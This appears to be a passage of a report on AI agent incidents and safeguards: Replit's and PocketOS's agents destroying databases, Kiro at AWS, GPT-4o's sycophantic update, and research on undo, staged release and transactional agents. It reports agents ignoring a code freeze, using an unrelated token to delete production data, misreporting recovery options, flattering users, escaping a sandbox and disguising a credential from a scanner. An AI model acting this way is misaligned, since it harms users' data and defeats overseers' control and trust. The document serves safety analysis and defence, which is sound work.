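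SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That may explain its wrong answer about the feature, but it could have told Lemkin that it lacked the information. If he had believed the answer for a week, the history he needed might have expired. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

The damage was limited, since Lemkin described the app as a demo, though one with real data. The Stack considered the whole affair overblown.

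### Replit's repairs

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within about three days announced fixes. The main fix gives each app separate development and production databases and, by default, lets the agent change only the development database. This would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored every warning, but it doesn't stop a user from later publishing a faulty change to production.

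Replit also improved its rollback system and gave the agent access to its documentation. According to Replit's current documentation, returning to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but does not affect production. The agent therefore loses any warning given since the checkpoint, and the user may need to repeat it.

Replit provides point-in-time recovery for production databases, which is on by default and covers seven days. After restoring a database, a user can go further back but not forward, so the user should start with the latest moment before the damage.

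Replit released Plan mode on September 5, 2025 (Replit, 2025). In this mode, the agent can inspect the code, search documentation and propose work, but it can't change anything until the user approves, according to *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025). Claude Code had introduced a similar mode in June.

Plan mode resembles Terraform's plan-then-apply workflow, but the agent lists tasks instead of exact changes. A user might approve "update the customer table" without knowing that the agent will delete a column to do it. SaaStr also doubts that the mode can enforce a code freeze. Once a user leaves Plan mode to build one feature, the agent can change the rest of the code again.

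### PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data on Railway, a hosting service. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it found a credential mismatch.
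2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that gives a program permission to use Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything else. He says the deletion took nine seconds.

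The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

News reports give different dates and losses because the story changed over several days:

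| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24 | The agent deletes the volume |
| Saturday, April 25 | Crane publishes his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion |
| Monday, April 27 | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| Friday, May 1 | Railway announces a 48-hour delay for deletions through its API |

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, gives the date of Crane's post, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his message about the recovery. Crane had been waiting roughly 30 hours when he wrote his post, and Railway recovered the data later. Early articles such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the wait as a 30-hour outage and said that all the backups were lost.

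### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and quoted its documentation as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the API call made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, whether or not they have set up their own.

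These accounts are compatible if Crane could no longer see or use the recent backups but Railway still had a copy. Abdelwahab says PocketOS recovered all its data, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used or how it was combined with bookings made after Friday. Crane's complaint about the delay is still valid, because after more than 30 hours Railway had not been able to tell him whether recovery was possible.

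They also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one for managing domains could not delete storage. Railway has four kinds of access, and Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions for only one of them, outside apps that a user has authorized. A token limited to staging would probably have saved the database, but Crane may have needed one limited to production to manage his live domains, and that might not have prevented the deletion.

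TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging, but the token also worked in production. Keeping the two environments separate therefore depended on the agent using the right credentials.

### Amazon's reply about Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

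Amazon publicly disputed the report. It said the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China (Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh). Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it.

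The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon replied that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work, but didn't say whether Kiro deleted the environment. Its argument is true of the permissions, since anyone using the role could have deleted the environment. But it doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen deletion as the repair.

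Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users change its settings, according to a spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

### Which safeguards were missing

| Case | Practice | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate development and production databases | Missing |
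| Replit | A code freeze enforced by permissions | Missing |
| Replit | Rollback of the database | Present, though the agent denied it |
| PocketOS | A token limited to managing domains | Missing |
| PocketOS | A token limited to one project and environment | Available but not used |
| PocketOS | Soft delete | Present in the dashboard, bypassed through the API |
| PocketOS | Off-site backup | Present, but Crane didn't know |
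| Kiro | A correctly limited role | Missing, according to Amazon |
| Kiro | Mandatory peer review for production access | Missing |

Railway customers who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the API now has the same delay, and Abdelwahab says Railway also delays the deletion of backups.

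Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message. That would have stopped the deletion, but it would also interrupt automated scripts that use the API. A soft delete lets those scripts keep working, but someone has to notice the mistake before the data is permanently erased. Crane reported the deletion within ten minutes, but a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon would end before employees return from a weekend off. Atlassian chose 14 days for its delayed deletions.

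### What a person with the same token could have done

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same API call. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database service that couldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one and chose the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an AI agent.

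A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's system later closed the discussion automatically, and no recovery was recorded there. By Abdelwahab's account, Railway might have had a disaster backup of this volume too. Hosting company employees, like AI agents, can therefore say that data is gone when it may be recoverable. After a deletion, customers should ask the hosting company to check every copy it holds.

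The missing delay was a fault in Railway's API, because it affected people and agents alike. The token's excessive access was another fault in the API. At Replit, a person working on the app could also have damaged live data in the shared database. The mistaken guess at PocketOS was an ordinary one, since antjanlaban also deleted a volume without correctly identifying it.

The agents also made mistakes of their own. Lemkin's agent changed the database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything, then gave him false information about recovery. Crane's agent used a token meant for another purpose to delete storage that nobody had asked it to delete. An employee might do the same, but most would probably ask before using a credential they found in an unrelated file.

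### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

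A language model writes such an answer the same way it writes any other text, by predicting what should come next in the conversation. It can often describe the commands it ran correctly if they appear in the conversation, but it has no reliable record of the computation that led it to choose them. When a user asks for a reason, the model can produce a plausible one whether or not that reason affected its choice. An angry question may also make an apology the most likely answer.

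Some of what the agent wrote doesn't fit the facts well. It said it had broken a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", but it had deleted a storage volume through Railway's API. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover that deletion, though its purpose may. Lemkin's agent was similarly unreliable. In the conversation where it explained its conduct, it also wrongly said that rollback was impossible.

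Server logs are better evidence of what an agent did. To learn why it did it, researchers could repeat the task many times in a copy of the environment, changing one condition at a time. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 12 of 100 runs. If it still does so in 11 of 100 after they rewrite the git rule to cover all deletions, the rule's wording probably made little difference. If it never does so after they fix the credential mismatch, the mismatch was probably the trigger. Neither company has published such a test.

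Abdelwahab also explains the deletion by saying the agent decided it was a reasonable step. He adds that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas people stop and ask for help. Both are plausible, but he gives no data on how often either happens.

### Speed, other routes and permissions

Crane's figure of nine seconds is for the API call. That left no time for anyone to intervene, but a person's script could have made the same call just as quickly. The figure doesn't measure how long the agent took to get from the credential mismatch to the deletion, where an agent is likely to be much faster than a person.

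Agents also run more commands than people do, so they can cause far more damage without being more careless. Suppose a person runs 20 commands a day on live systems and an agent runs 2,000, and one command in 10,000 does serious damage in both cases. The person will cause an accident about once every 500 days and the agent about once every five.

Crane's agent also looked for another route when it lacked access. An operator therefore has to count every credential the agent can find as part of its access. If the online shop gives an agent a staging token but runs it on a laptop that also holds an administrator's token, the agent in effect has both. The shop could instead run it on a separate machine that holds only the staging token.

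Both Lemkin and Crane relied partly on written instructions. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 occasions when it might break the instruction, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a permission is enforced, the server rejects a forbidden request however the agent interprets its instructions. Crane makes the same argument and wants limits built into the API and its tokens. Instructions are still useful for choices that permissions can't express, such as which of two permitted repairs to try first.

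Permissions also fail if someone sets them incorrectly, as Amazon says happened with Kiro, or if the software doesn't enforce them. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop, and a member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a "critical bug" in how Cursor enforced its Plan Mode. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic to the PocketOS deletion.

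Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service that offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens, which it doesn't store on the customer's computer. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent using the service could still find an old token on the same computer and call the API directly, as Crane's agent did.

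## Releasing AI models and their actions in stages

The agents at Replit and PocketOS changed live data in one step, without a small first stage that could have exposed the mistake. AI companies can release a new model in stages, as they would other software, and operators can stage the actions an agent takes. Both are harder than staging a change to a website, because a model can run without technical errors and still behave badly.

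### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways:

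| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Impressions of staff who use the model at length | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Not reported separately |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage when a small group of users gets the new version | Users seemed to like it |

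None of these checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, but their research on related problems was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed good metrics against the testers' vague unease and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

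Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, so acting on an impression feels risky.

The A/B test was also badly suited to detecting this fault, because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had started using as part of the model's training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. Such a model would do well in this test, and giving the update to more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, because its engineers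 had built their own wrong assumption into it.

OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused the problem, including the new ratings signal and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored the update for two days, so most of the observation came after everyone had it. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Neither step could undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

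OpenAI said it would now let concerns about behavior block a release even when the figures look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Flattery can please a user at once and do harm weeks later, so a two-day trial that counts ratings may miss the harm.

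### Pausing an internal model in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI first gave a new model, built to work alone for very long periods, only to a limited group inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access after seeing failures that the company's tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on the submission. A 30-minute test would have missed the new model's failure.

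OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the method. The copying did little harm, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a secret.

In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions individually was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would approve. It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work until a user reviews it. It also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.

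Before restoring access, OpenAI repeated a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gives no count. The model also did not always misbehave in the same way when a task was repeated. OpenAI judged all the missed actions low in severity. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

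OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious bypass of the safeguards in the following weeks. Outsiders can't judge how much that means without knowing how many tasks the model did. The limited release was still useful in a way the GPT-4o trial was not, because staff examined what the model did as well as whether people liked it.

### GoEX: undo in place of prior approval

Limiting who can use a model doesn't limit what a single action can do. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each action beforehand. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that people check the result afterward instead, since understanding a program before it runs is often harder than looking at what it did.

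The GoEX system relies on two protections, the first of which is undo. When an agent calls another company's service, GoEX looks for a matching reverse call in a list, and if it finds none, has a language model write one. The list has to be specific. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, for example, but the delete command may also need the number of messages to delete. For stronger protection, developers can fill in the list themselves and limit the agent to actions on it.

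For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. With "reversal", the database makes the change at once and the language model writes a second command to reverse it. Other users can keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong. GoEX first tests it on a small imitation of the database, which the language model also writes, so one misunderstanding could make both the command and its test wrong. With "versioning", the database holds the change in an open transaction until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees the undo but slows service.

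The second protection, damage confinement, is for actions that have no undo. GoEX releases only the credentials for services named in the user's request, so an agent asked to send a Slack message doesn't receive the user's bank password. It finds those services by searching the request for their names, which is a crude test because "don't use Slack" also contains the name.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that checking a result is not always better than checking how it was produced. They would rather taste a cake than read its recipe, but for an audit report they would rather check how it was prepared. *GoEX* describes a design and reports no measured experiment, so it doesn't show how often the reverse commands work.

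### STRATUS: a rule against making things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo on a harder job, in which agents repair faults in cloud systems without asking anyone. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair and a fourth can undo the repair. STRATUS measures how bad the fault is with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

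If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, it undoes the commands in reverse order. Repeated attempts therefore can't leave the system worse than the original fault did.

This guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. It also assumes the limit of 20 commands, which keeps each attempt short. STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Its designers admit that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that perfect undo is difficult in a real cloud.

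The guarantee also covers only the state between attempts. In one example, a failed upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before STRATUS returns it to 15. Customers would be affected while the severity was at 30, even though other agents never see that state. The formula doesn't count lost data, so a repair that cleared every alert by destroying old orders would count as an improvement.

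The researchers tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It repaired nine of 13 faults in the first set, compared with six for the next-best agent, and nine of 18 in the second. They then removed parts of the system and repeated the first set:

| Version | Faults repaired, out of 13 |
|---|---:|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 |

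This is good evidence that undo can make an agent more capable as well as safer, since failed repairs seem to have left the system harder to fix. But the test included only 13 faults, so each one changes the result by almost eight percentage points. STRATUS was also slower, taking about 14 minutes per fault compared with four for the next-best agent.

The result from the second set is weaker because STRATUS solved eight of its problems by restarting the failing parts. This worked because the testing tool didn't recognize the restarted parts, so it stopped injecting the fault. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

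### Holding back what nobody can undo

Several systems published in 2026 treat an agent's work as a transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a series of steps that takes effect only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls the steps back or compensates for them.

The main difficulty is rolling back steps that have effects outside the system. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email.

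To test this, the researchers made 500 attempts to send an email from a task that then failed or was abandoned. A correct system would send none of them:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labeled as reversible | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also sent none of the wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most in practice because a person has to label every tool correctly, and one wrong label removes most of the protection.

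Atomix did less well when the tools were unreliable. On simulated customer-service tasks where each call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 of 30 cleanly. Restarting from a checkpoint completed 16, and the other methods completed at most two. The 30% fault rate was a stress test, so real tools should fail much less often.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is correct, so if every booking succeeds but the agent has the wrong address, Atomix will send the message there. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the content. In its example, an agent reads a log containing a password-like key, summarizes it and posts the summary to Slack. Each step is normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon tracks which data each result came from, makes local changes on a separate copy, and checks the whole task before releasing anything.

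In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while a combination of existing defenses stopped 14. Even if the 45 were a fair sample of real tasks, a system that missed 6% of violations would have about a 6% chance of catching all 45. Cordon also finished ordinary tasks about a quarter faster than an unprotected agent, but that excludes time spent waiting for human approval, which could be the largest delay.

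Agent systems also differ in how they handle undoing actions. SagaLLM (2025) applies the idea of sagas to agents and prepares a compensating action to undo each step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, since the model may invent them. *Agent libOS* (2026) doesn't compensate automatically and treats any compensation as a new action that needs its own permission.

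This work is far ahead of its use in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one study of agent applications in production, and most of the evidence came from code repositories and test systems.

### Correcting 10,000 balances

Suppose a fault in the online shop's delivery code overcharged 10,000 customers by an average of $4. The shop asks an agent to repay them in store credit, $40,000 in total. It could release the credits like this:

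| Stage | Accounts credited | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Dry run | 0 | Check the list of accounts and amounts |
| First group | 10 | Cover unusual cases, such as merged or closed accounts |
| 1% | 100 | Find problems nobody thought of |
| The rest | 9,890 | Finish in batches of up to 1,000 |

Staff check a sample of the amounts in the dry run against the original orders, then save the list so that the agent can't recalculate it later. The shop also caps each credit at $20. If the agent has confused cents with dollars and listed $400 instead of $4, the cap blocks the credit.

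The live stages can reveal errors that the list doesn't show. Suppose the shop's software applies a credit twice to the 2% of accounts that customers have merged. The list would show no error. Ten random accounts would have an 18% chance of including a merged one (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and another 100 would have an 87% chance. Staff should therefore choose the first ten deliberately and the next 100 at random.

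After each batch, a separate program compares every new balance with the list and halts the work if any differs. If the fault got past the first 110 accounts, the first batch of 1,000 would contain about 20 merged accounts, and the program would halt the work after that batch, before the rest of the 200 merged accounts went wrong.

The shop can undo a credit by subtracting it, but only while the customer still has it. If 5% of customers spend their credit within a day, five of the 100 will have spent it by the time staff find a fault the next morning, compared with 500 if the shop had credited everyone at once. The agent should add or subtract an amount instead of overwriting the balance, because a customer may have made a purchase since the dry run. Like the shop's card charges, each credit needs its own reference number so that a retry doesn't apply it twice.

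### One large payment and one email

Suppose the agent has to pay a supplier $400,000. A dry run can show the amount and the bank account, but there are no similar payments to try first. The shop could start by sending $1 and asking the supplier to confirm it arrived. That would test the bank details but not whether the shop owes $400,000.

Splitting the payment into 100 parts of $4,000 helps even less. If a criminal has replaced the supplier's bank details, every part will go through normally, and the shop may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier complains. The shop may then need the recipient's cooperation to reverse the payment.

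If an agent gets an error message when it tries to make a payment, it has to check whether the payment went through before retrying. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error from a remote service doesn't prove the action failed.

An email can't be usefully sent in stages or truly undone. A dry run shows exactly what the recipient will read, so a person can check all of it beforehand. Holding the message for ten minutes gives the sender time to notice a wrong address. But once the wrong person has read a confidential price list, the shop can only apologize or ask them to delete it.

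Stages and undo are separate protections, and an action may have either without the other:

| Action | Can the shop try a small part first? | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 store credits | Yes | Yes, until customers spend them |
| Newsletter to 10,000 people | Yes | No |
| One $400,000 payment | Not usefully | Perhaps, with the recipient's help |
| One private email | No | No, once someone has read it |

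### Five assumptions behind staged release

**Staging works better with many similar small units.** The credits are so alike that the results of 100 are a good guide to the rest. An agent's ordinary work is much more varied. If an agent answers 100 customer questions without trouble, the shop learns almost nothing about what the agent will do when it first encounters a broken credential, as the one at PocketOS did. Staging works best when an agent has one repetitive job, and much less well when it has general access.

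A canary release can only catch harm that shows up while it is running. A doubled credit shows up in seconds, but OpenAI took two days after the full release to recognize the problem with GPT-4o. Long tasks delay the evidence further. If an agent works on each task for a week, a one-day canary will end before any task is finished.

STRATUS and Atomix work well on files, settings and bookings, where somebody has written a reliable undo, but they can't make information secret again. With its closed GitHub submission, for example, OpenAI could remove the page but not what other people had learned from it. An undo can also fail when several agents are working at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may then require changes to the others'.

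OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. A model may also detect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In that case, a first stage without problems would not be evidence about the later stages.

Staged releases depend on **a gate the system can't alter**, and this is the assumption that AI agents most clearly break. OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, behavior that engineers don't have to expect from a faulty web server in a canary release. Atomix controls only calls that pass through its own adapters, so an agent that finds another credential, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass it. In the balance example, the service that stores the balances should therefore enforce the $20 cap, and the agent should have no permission to change the cap, the saved list or the program that stops the agent.

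An operator can do something about the fifth assumption with ordinary permissions. The second and fourth are harder because the operator may not know that those assumptions have failed.

### When to ask first

The best argument for undo is that people can't approve every action an agent takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 83 hours, so in practice people would stop reading them. Chen, Pan and colleagues say human operators can already barely keep up with large clouds. If 99% of the actions have a reliable undo, a person can check the other 100 properly in 50 minutes.

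Prior approval sometimes costs more than it saves. If one store credit in 1,000 is wrong and costs $5 to correct, each unchecked credit costs the shop half a cent on average. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends half a minute checking each credit, each check costs 25 cents.

For an irreversible action, the same arithmetic can favor approval. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and each mistake costs $10,000, the average loss is $10 per payment. A 25-cent check is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only 3% of the mistakes. Compensation is no substitute for approval, since it still let out 400 of the 500 emails in the Atomix results. The five-plane architecture requires explicit authorization for any action that nobody can compensate for.

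Both sides mostly accept this division. Patil and colleagues concede that some actions can't be undone, and Atomix lets reversible actions go ahead without waiting. They disagree about actions in between. GoEX treats deleting a Slack message as undoing it, while Cordon holds the message back until it has checked the whole task. Cordon's choice is safer for anything confidential, because deletion doesn't help if a colleague has already read the message. GoEX's choice is fine for a note about lunch, which doesn't need to wait for approval. Whether an action counts as reversible therefore has to depend on what the message contains as well as on which tool sends it, and an operator who isn't sure should treat the action as irreversible.
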